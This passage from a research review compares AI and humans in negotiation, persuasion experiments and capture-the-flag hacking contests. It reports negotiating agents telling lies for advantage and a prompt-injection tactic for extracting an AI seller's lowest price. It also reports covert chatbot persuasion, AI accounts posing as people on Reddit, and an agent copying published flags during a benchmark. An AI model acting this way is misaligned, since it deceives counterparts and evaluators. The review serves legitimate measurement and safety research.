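The employees didn't seem to notice a difference between the two models. They rated the models' deals as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred what Haiku got them. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Herold and colleagues, however, found that competitive instructions did help against people, so a tactic's success against other AI agents may be a poor predictor of its success against humans.

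Specialised training can matter more than model size in negotiation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a medium-sized model, trained on the financial results of its own bargains, that obtained more than twice the gains of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. AI negotiators can therefore probably do better than GPT-5 did against students.

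*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that telling the seller's AI agent the buyer's priorities helped the buyer more than the seller. The agents understood what the other side wanted, but tended to accommodate it instead of asking for something in return.

Lying seems to give agents a small advantage. Zhu and colleagues had a language model check the agents' messages for false factual claims and found about one for every three messages from GPT-5.2. An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about three percentage points more of the value being divided. A person might catch such lies more or less often than another model would.

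Results like these may not carry over to human counterparts, and Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence as mixed. They suggest using large AI tournaments to find promising strategies, then smaller experiments with people to measure where the results differ. In the Osaka experiment, for example, people made less generous offers to an AI than to a person. Project Deal matters more directly to people because someone who sends a weak agent to bargain with a strong one can lose money without knowing it.

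### Manipulating an AI negotiator

People can also try to trick an AI negotiator instead of bargaining with it. One method is prompt injection, or hiding instructions in text the AI will read. For example, a buyer might pose as the seller's company in a message and order the AI to reveal the lowest price it can accept.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the original report on the MIT competition, lists prompt injection among the techniques specific to AI bargaining and calls for defences against it. But the targets were other competitors' agents, so the competition can't show how much a customer would gain by trying it on a company's chatbot. Good evidence on that is missing, and Project Deal doesn't supply it because its participants were colleagues with little reason to attack one another's agents.

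Some models have revealed their bargaining position without being tricked. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models playing sellers often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, although their instructions forbade it. A buyer who knows that price can offer barely more and take nearly all the gains from the deal. Human negotiators in the same exercise settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. Newer and larger models may be better at concealing their lowest price, but their average share of the gains wouldn't show whether they are. If one customer finds a message that reliably extracts the price and posts it online, every later customer can use it.

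## Randomised persuasion contests

A persuader with nothing to trade has to change what the other person believes or wants, while a negotiator can win agreement by giving something up, such as part of the price. To measure persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to talk to an AI or a human and ask for their opinion before and after the conversation.

### How the experiments work

A computer assigns each participant at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group that chats with an AI about a neutral topic. Participants rate a claim, for example that bus travel should be free, from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

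The control group shows how much ratings change without any persuasion, for instance because people think harder the second time. Suppose all three groups start with an average of 50. Afterwards the average is 64 in the AI group, 58 in the human group and 51 in the control group. Compared with the control group, the AI's effect is 13 points and the humans' is 7, so the AI leads by 6. Because the assignment was random, the AI's lead is unlikely to be due simply to more open-minded listeners.

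In this kind of judged contest, the AI and the human persuaders talk to different listeners, so neither side can rebut the other. The design measures each side's effect on listeners well, but a 6-point lead doesn't show who would win if both addressed the same person, as rival campaigns do. The human might expose a weak argument that the listener had accepted from the AI, or the AI might answer every objection well.

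In early experiments, AI had no clear advantage on average. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, summarises the result as AI and people being roughly equally persuasive. However, the human persuaders were often weak, since online workers paid a flat fee earn nothing extra by persuading anyone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, offered the most persuasive workers a bonus, and AI still did better. Low motivation therefore doesn't fully explain AI's performance against people, but these workers were still amateurs.

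### Champions, canvassers and a coaching tool

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger opponents. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. A conversation could last two to ten turns and typically took 14 minutes. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or to one of the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

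| Human persuaders | Number | Basic pay per hour | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About 13 conversations in a qualifying tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
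| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | As above, then more research and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round knockout on the same task. Every debater had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000, and the selected laypeople and debaters also earned about £8 per conversation, depending on how well they did relative to the AI.

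Skill and preparation helped, since the debaters' effect was nearly twice that of random members of the public. Long experience helped less than one might expect, since people who had come through a tournament in typed persuasion did about as well as professional canvassers who had held thousands of conversations. This is perhaps because canvassers can't use their voice and manner when they type.

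A group average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg's team estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best individual, a coached debater, moved listeners by 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI. The method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, which reduces the influence of chance but could understate the effect of someone exceptional. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

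The lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the position at the start and 3.7 points among people who already leaned towards it. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who starts at 85 can't move up by more than 15.

The debaters had a disadvantage that pay and research couldn't remove. The AI had been instructed to concentrate on giving information, based on earlier experiments that compared several strategies, while the debaters had received no feedback on which of their conversations worked. So 43 of them came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

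Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims that someone could check. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. Measured against the AI models in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

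Kellin Pelrine repeatedly beat a superhuman Go program after studying games it had lost. The debaters gained much less from studying their AI opponent, possibly because they never faced it directly and so couldn't exploit its weaknesses as Pelrine had exploited the Go program's. They could only try to imitate the AI, and they couldn't type 300 words in a second as it could.

### The AI at human speed

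In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI with human limits to the second experiment, alongside the coached debaters and the ordinary AI.

Limiting the speed was easy. Software held back each message for a random time that averaged 92 seconds. Limiting the length was harder because models that received an instruction to write about 51 words missed the target, some by writing too much and others too little. Cutting messages off in mid-sentence would have ruined them, so the researchers changed the instruction every day to make the overall average come out right:

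new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If the model averages 45 words over the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51.

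The limited AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message over 1,396 conversations. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The ordinary AI beat the same debaters by 4.1 points and the limited AI by 4.2.

Message for message, the AI was about as persuasive as well-prepared champions. Its lead came from how much it could write in the time, an advantage no real campaign would give up. The experiment can't separate length from speed, since both changed together. Testing an AI that wrote long messages slowly, or short ones instantly, would show which mattered more. The humans also couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a real campaigner can keep a file of prepared answers and send 300 words with one click. Prepared answers might narrow the gap, although they would fit each listener less well.

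### More claims, true or false

The extra words seem to have mattered because they contained more checkable claims. The ordinary AI made about 37 per conversation and the limited version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, it made no clear difference whether the ordinary AI or a human had made them.

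Listeners' own ratings are consistent with this. The limits took about 12 points each off their scores for the strength of the AI's arguments and for how much they had learned. Their scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by half as much, and they found the slower AI more humanlike.

Whether claims were true appeared to matter little. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation, less than the total number of claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction is hard to apply when a listener gets 37 claims within a quarter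 of an hour and can't tell which are false.

However, the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random. The groups they compared also differed in other ways, and one of those differences could produce a strong correlation across 13 averages. Even if making more claims does increase persuasion, the reason is unclear. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

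The coaching results also fit the theory imperfectly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made about three before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The limited AI made about 12 and only drew with them. If the number of claims alone decided the outcome, the AI should have won. Either the debaters chose better claims, or some other strength made up the difference.

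Experiments that change what the AI may say give firmer evidence. In one by Lin and colleagues, chatbots talked to voters about real election candidates. Forbidding the chatbots to use facts cut their persuasive effect by more than half, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. This shows that facts contribute to persuasion, but not that using more of them makes a chatbot more persuasive.

Accuracy does seem to matter when the AI is arguing for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information were much less effective at promoting the conspiracy, presumably because few true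 facts support one. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief, and one of the models, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. The same instruction would probably limit persuasion much less on policy questions, where both sides have plenty of true facts.

### Debates with rebuttal

In a formal debate, unlike in the randomised conversations, an opponent argues back. IBM's Project Debater was the best-known early debating system. In 2019 it lost a live debate on preschool subsidies to the champion debater Harish Natarajan in an audience vote. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) point out in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* that Project Debater used simplified, shortened formats meant for lay audiences. Their system handles a full competitive policy debate, and expert coaches preferred the cases it built.

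Language models soon closed much of the gap with experienced debaters. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a system of four AI agents, which handled searching, analysing, writing and reviewing. In 200 debates on Chinese motions that also involved ten experienced human debaters, the system performed about as well as the humans.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) put Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from 2024, into 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Each debate had six turns and followed the Oxford style, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Five people rated an anonymous transcript of each debate. The model won 51.2% of the verdicts and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. With 100 debates, the margin of error is up to ten percentage points either way, so the model could have been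 somewhat better or worse than its opponents.

The raters generally scored the model higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Their own opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won. The model is old and mediocre by current standards, so it is a weak test of what AI can do now. But it competed about evenly with people trained to find flaws in arguments, which suggests that rebuttal alone doesn't defeat an AI persuader.

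In a different design, the listener is also the opponent. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, randomly assigned 900 people to debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. Each person had to defend one side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and the study measured how far they moved towards the other side. Having to argue a case probably made people harder to persuade, since in most versions of the experiment they ended up more committed to the side they had defended.

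GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents only when it knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that the participant would report more agreement with the opponent's side were then 81% higher than in debates between two people without such data. When GPT-4 lacked the data, the odds were 22% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher. The same information did not detectably help human opponents.

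The experiment no longer shows that personalisation caused GPT-4's lead over humans, though the lead itself stands. It had appeared to show this for over a year, until Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The correct P value for the difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

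The experiment also limits what one can infer from the speed test. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more than it did, so its lead can't have come from volume. An AI can apparently beat ordinary people with fewer words, though it needed more to beat coached champions.

### From opinions to donations

Changing a rating on a scale takes a listener no effort, so it may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. But the two effects didn't necessarily occur together, and the information-packed conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to act.

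The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used real money and a different strategy. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The model had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

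Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. More people donated after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts. The ratio of about three to one is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 15 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11 to 18.

This is the best evidence that AI's advantage extends to action, but the action was very easy. Only £1 was at stake, and it had arrived as a bonus minutes earlier. Asking people for a monthly payment from their own bank accounts would be a harder test, and a canvasser's ability to win trust in person might matter more there.

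### How long the effects last

In an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change a month after talking to GPT-4o. In the election experiment by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the change remained some weeks later.

In the longest follow-up, 2,782 of the listeners from the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues rated their policies again after five to ten months, in September 2026.

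| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) |

The AI's effect had shrunk by about 85%, and the humans' had become too small to detect. In the donation experiment, listeners got another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

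Because the effect fades, little of the original 13-point change would remain by an election held six months after the conversations. But a lasting change of nearly 2 points from one chat of about 14 minutes is hard to explain as participants only being polite to the researchers. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether each conversation would only restore the same short-lived change, an important question for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

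### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment on AI persuasion during daily chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

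Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't show that hidden persuasion fails, because it doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of how many arguments people met. Someone who asks a chatbot mostly about recipes and homework gives it few openings to discuss economic policy, so the covert group may have met far fewer arguments in eight weeks than the open group met in one sitting. The open conversation also came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. An AI that steered every conversation towards politics would present more arguments, but users would be more likely to notice and leave.

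Whichever explanation is right, the result makes it harder to infer political influence from persuasion experiments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

A second kind of secrecy hides who is making a public argument. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, AI accounts posing as people posted 1,783 comments over about four months without permission. They received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that changed their view. That is about one for every 13 comments, a high rate for ordinary internet use. But people who post on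 this forum have asked for counterarguments, and the total doesn't show how human commenters would have done in the same threads.

It is unclear how much an AI gains by hiding its identity. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three-quarters of the people facing GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards its side. Some may have found it easier to concede to a machine, and others may have guessed they were facing one because the arguments were so well written. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people instead became more critical when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. In experiments, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive, so disclosure rules alone are probably weak protection.

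### Attention and speech

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Because these experiments pay participants to engage with the messages, they guarantee the first step and measure the second. The same is true of the two survey experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), since all 19,145 participants were already taking a survey. In those experiments, models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

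Low reply rates can remove most of the effect. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterms that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and at most a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If a campaign with the same reply rate texted 100,000 people, and all 1,700 who replied moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across the 100,000 would be about 0.2 points. Even this is an overestimate, because many people will leave before the AI has made its case, and most of the change will fade within months.

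Conversation also demands more attention than a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single message it had written. A campaign would therefore have a larger total effect with the message if it could get twice as many people to read it as to hold a conversation.

Nearly all these contests also took place in writing, which suits an AI that can produce 294 words at once. On a telephone call, both sides would have to speak at a pace the listener could follow, a limit much like the one in the second experiment, and the AI's lead over a good human speaker might largely disappear. Voice also adds tone and rapport, which could help either side. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions, but it compared an AI given different instructions with a control group, so it can't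 show how a human speaker would have done.

The persuaders and listeners were also strangers to each other. People already trust their doctor or an old friend, so an AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater may still be less persuasive than either of them.

The objection about attention is strongest for mass politics, where most people can ignore the message, and much weaker where listening is part of someone's job. An employee who reviews an AI system's work, or decides whether to give it more access, has to read what it writes and may do so every day. That employee resembles the paid participant in a 14-minute conversation more closely than a voter deleting a text message does. However, a reviewer who expects to be misled should also be harder to persuade.

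## Open hacking competitions

Hacking competitions already attract thousands of people who take part for fun or prestige, whereas a persuasion experiment has to pay its thousands of participants. A computer marks the competitors' answers. In a capture the flag (CTF) competition, teams search for hidden strings of text, called flags, by solving security problems or breaking into systems that the organisers built for the competition. Hundreds of CTFs take place every year, and since 2025 AI developers have often entered their AI systems in them.

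### Challenge boards and live attacks

A beginner's challenge might be the single line "iodj{khoor}" with a hint about Julius Caesar, who wrote secret messages by shifting each letter three places along the alphabet. Shifting the letters back gives "flag{hello}", which the team submits for points. Harder challenges hide the flag inside a compiled program or behind a flaw in a website.

In the most common format, called Jeopardy after the American quiz show, every team gets the same few dozen challenges, and the team with the most points at the end wins. Speed usually breaks ties. Teams work in parallel, and one team's solution doesn't make a challenge harder for the others, but it can affect their points. Many competitions use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge is worth less as more teams solve it, so the few challenges that almost nobody can solve often decide the winner.

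*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the attack-and-defence format, in which each team looks for flaws in network services and uses them to steal flags from the others, while repairing its own services without taking them offline. The teams compete directly, since a team loses points when another attacks it successfully. The best-known example is the final at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. A team called Blue Water won it in August 2026 with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797, according to Georgia Tech, which supplied nine of the team's members. A new rule let teams recover part of the points for a stolen flag if they could find it in recordings of their network traffic.

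AI systems have met human teams mostly on challenge boards, so most of their results come from races.

### Twentieth out of how many?

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions from March 2025 that are still the usual baseline. Their organisation, Palisade Research, ran the first, AI vs. Humans, with the training company Hack The Box. It lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Seven AI agents took part without human help. Four solved 19 challenges, and the best, CAI from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, came 20th.

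Petrov and Volkov put the AI's 20th place in the top 5% because 403 teams had registered. Only 158 teams solved anything, and 20th place among those is in the top 13%. The 5% figure counts teams that signed up but never started as teams the AI beat, while the 13% figure leaves out teams that tried but solved nothing.

Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 of about 150 active human teams solved all 20 challenges. Those teams would have filled the first 19 places, so CAI was the fastest of the teams that missed one challenge. The challenges were too easy to show how far CAI was behind the leaders.

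Published team counts differ slightly. Hack The Box reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges, rather than four of seven. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude, counts 161 teams, eight of them AI. Claude came 30th with 19 solutions, which matches an entry from an AI company that Petrov and Volkov list as "FCT". The two reports probably describe the same run, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

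The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and more varied. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th, roughly the top 10% of the 8,129 human teams that registered and the top 21% of the 3,994 that solved at least one. Palisade's own agents solved five, three and two. The best of these had solved 19 out of 20 a week earlier, but its scaffold wasn't designed to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the new challenges required.

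CAI's developers, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), report a different score for the same event in *Cybersecurity AI*. They count 30 of 77 flags, which is 39% rather than 32%. Both scores can be right because some challenges contained several flags. The developers also say they switched CAI off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, and that human teams overtook it while it was idle.

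### From solve times to a time horizon

Palisade also used data from Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, the measure METR uses for AI agents. Hack The Box measures how long the median participant takes from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov compared these times with the agents' successes and failures to find the length of challenge that agents solved half the time.

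Suppose agents solve 90% of the challenges that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour, and 10% of those that take five hours. Their time horizon is then one hour. Palisade's actual estimate was also about one hour. Using only the times of the better human teams changed the figure but not its order of magnitude.

The horizon estimate could be too high or too low. The clock presumably keeps running while a participant eats, sleeps or works on something else, which would make challenges look longer than they are and the horizon too high. But people who give up never produce a solve time, so the times for the hardest challenges come only from people good enough to finish them, which would make the horizon too low. CAI's early stop may also have lowered the estimate, since CAI may never have tried some of the challenges counted as failures.

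### From the top 3% to zero

Anthropic entered Claude in seven security competitions in 2025. Two were network defence contests, and the other five used challenge boards.

| Competition | Human field | Claude solved | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, March | Aimed at secondary-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Open to anyone | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
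| PlaidCTF, April | Expert teams | None | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Expert teams | None | Not given |
| Airbnb, June | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude placed in the top 3% at PicoCTF, a competition aimed at secondary-school students, but within a month it scored zero at PlaidCTF, where the challenges were much harder. Its PicoCTF percentile therefore depended as much on the students' ability as on its own. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's zero is weaker evidence of poor ability than it might seem.

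The result can also depend on when someone checks the scoreboard. In the Airbnb competition, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, then solved only two more in two days. Agents also had an early lead in METR's RE-Bench. Speed affects rank when many teams solve the same number of challenges. At AI vs. Humans, the researcher responsible for Claude started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd instead of 30th if it had started on time.

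### Crowdsourced elicitation

Petrov and Volkov saw their competitions mainly as a way to find out what existing models could do. They chose the difficulty of the AI vs. Humans challenges so that one of Palisade's own agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14 of 20, while several others solved 19. A laboratory that tested only its own agent would have underestimated the models. This had happened before with Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, where the success rate on one type of memory flaw was originally 5%, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with simple changes to the agent.

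Palisade therefore proposes crowdsourced elicitation, in which outsiders compete for prizes by getting the best performance from AI. The prizes totaled only $7,500, but that figure leaves out the entrants' labor. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, so they must have had reasons to build it beyond the $750 prize for the top AI team. Another entrant also solved 19 challenges after spending 17 hours on the agent's design.

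Some teams that could win a prize don't enter. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, although Alias Robotics entered without an invitation. Petrov and Volkov suspect such companies serve private customers or prove themselves in other ways. The best result in an open competition is therefore a lower limit on what AI can do.

An AI's results depend on its tools as well as its prompts. At PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher was copying challenges into a chat window, and it did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security software. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a controlled comparison in which Gemini 3 Pro solved 42.5% of 200 older CTF challenges on an ordinary Linux system and 52% on Kali.

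### Are challenge boards a solved game?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that challenge boards have become "a solved game" for well-designed agents, citing CAI's record in five competitions in 2025. That record does not fully support the claim, and Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

In the four competitions that included human teams, CAI finished about 20th, 859th, sixth and 21st. It won a fifth competition, but that ranking included only AI teams. The company emphasises CAI's highest position during each event and attributes the lower final ranks to its decision to pause the system. In the Dragos competition on industrial control systems, for instance, CAI led after seven hours and finished sixth after the company stopped it halfway through the 48-hour event. By the company's account, however, after about 20 hours CAI had run out of challenges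 it was confident of solving.

CAI won NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran in November 2025. The competition gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams using AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that one human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32. CAI's developers report 41 of 45 flags, which may be the same result counted in flags instead of challenges. They count 155 AI teams, whereas Shapira gives 120 active AI teams and 958 active human-only teams. Hack The Box describes the 120 as "AI-augmented", so people could have been directing the work, and the teams' scores don't show what an autonomous agent could do.

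Across all teams, the AI-augmented teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69. Casual entrants in the human-only group probably explain part of the larger figure. Comparing only the best team from each group has the opposite bias, because the best of 958 teams will usually be stronger than the best of 120 even if the two groups are equally good on average.

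The case for the claim became much stronger in 2026. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a first-hand account of BSidesSF, a San Francisco competition with easy to medium challenges. Only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025, but 16 of the 688 teams did in 2026, and the top ten had automated the whole process. The account's author came fifth in 2025 playing alone, and estimated that the same effort without AI would have earned 75th place a year later. The 2026 winners ran several models on each challenge at once, with another model passing useful discoveries between them.

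A university competition in the same year provides better evidence about agents working alone. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents the same 17 new challenges that human teams had 24 hours to solve. The agents combined four scaffolds with three Claude models. The best agent placed second, with 4,900 of 7,700 points, and cost $96 in model fees. With weaker models, all the scaffolds did about equally badly, so there was a limit to what elicitation could achieve.

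Second place went to the best of 12 agents, and someone who had to choose one beforehand might have chosen a worse one. The human field was also inexperienced, with 17 of the 41 contestants who joined the study never having entered a CTF. But those 41 also had an AI assistant, and Tang and colleagues found that vague prompts often limited them more than the model's reasoning did. The agents avoided that problem by writing their own prompts, so people using AI can do worse than an AI working alone.

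Other autonomous entries have done well without winning. Qiushi reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that a team of agents ran unattended for a day at BearcatCTF 2026, solved 40 of 44 challenges and came 20th of 362. That is the developer's own account. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an "AI hacker" came 18th in the general division of the Codegate final in Seoul in July 2026. Codegate had 3,333 entrants, but the rank applies only to the finalists, so 18th could be close to last.

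Expert competitions remained difficult for AI for longer. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI still couldn't solve most challenges at DEF CON or hxp, another expert event, without human help. Challenges that depended on poorly documented software were especially hard for it. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested several agent designs on 30 web challenges. According to Shapira, the strongest designs solved 19. Of the 11 failures, seven came from not identifying the right flaw and four from failing to exploit it. The agents often missed flaws in the logic of a business process, which don't match a familiar technical pattern.

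Old challenges also make agents look better than they are. Shapira describes CTFusion, a study that ran three models on a public collection of past challenges and in five live competitions. The models solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. When one of the agents could search the web, it copied a published flag 63 times, according to the logs.

The claim was roughly true for easy and medium boards by the spring of 2026. It was false for the hardest boards at that time, but newer models have appeared since, and there is little evidence on fully autonomous entries at that level. "Solved" is also misleading, because CTF authors write new challenges for every event and can make them harder, whereas noughts and crosses stays solved because its rules never change. Include Security reports that some authors now try to anticipate what the next model will be able to do.

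Even a complete victory on challenge boards would leave much of a professional's work untested. Include Security notes that a CTF challenge is usually a small program with one definite answer. A tester working for a client may face millions of lines of code without knowing whether they contain a flaw, and must distinguish real flaws from features that only resemble them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend moving to attack-and-defence competitions, where an agent also has to adapt to opponents.

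### The disappearing human baseline

The human teams in a CTF have never been a representative sample, because people choose which competitions to enter and strong teams may skip an event with a small prize. Team sizes also vary. At AI vs. Humans, many top teams had five members, but a team of two came second. A newer problem is that organisers can no longer assume that a human team's score came from humans.

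That assumption no longer holds. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered at least one AI agent. Agents held 2.7% of the accounts and earned 4.6% of the points, according to Pogorelec. Their share of the points may understate their contribution, since a person can submit a flag that an agent found. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025, and half of all solutions arrived within 13.8 hours, compared with 26 hours in 2024. But the challenges and the entrants had also changed. Hack The Box, which sells training for security teams, acknowledges that its data don't show that AI caused the better results (Woollacott, 2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*). Strong teams may simply have adopted agents sooner.

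The AI hacker's result at Codegate is hard to interpret for the same reason. The human winners also used AI, and the Korean report attributes their success largely to how they combined several models.

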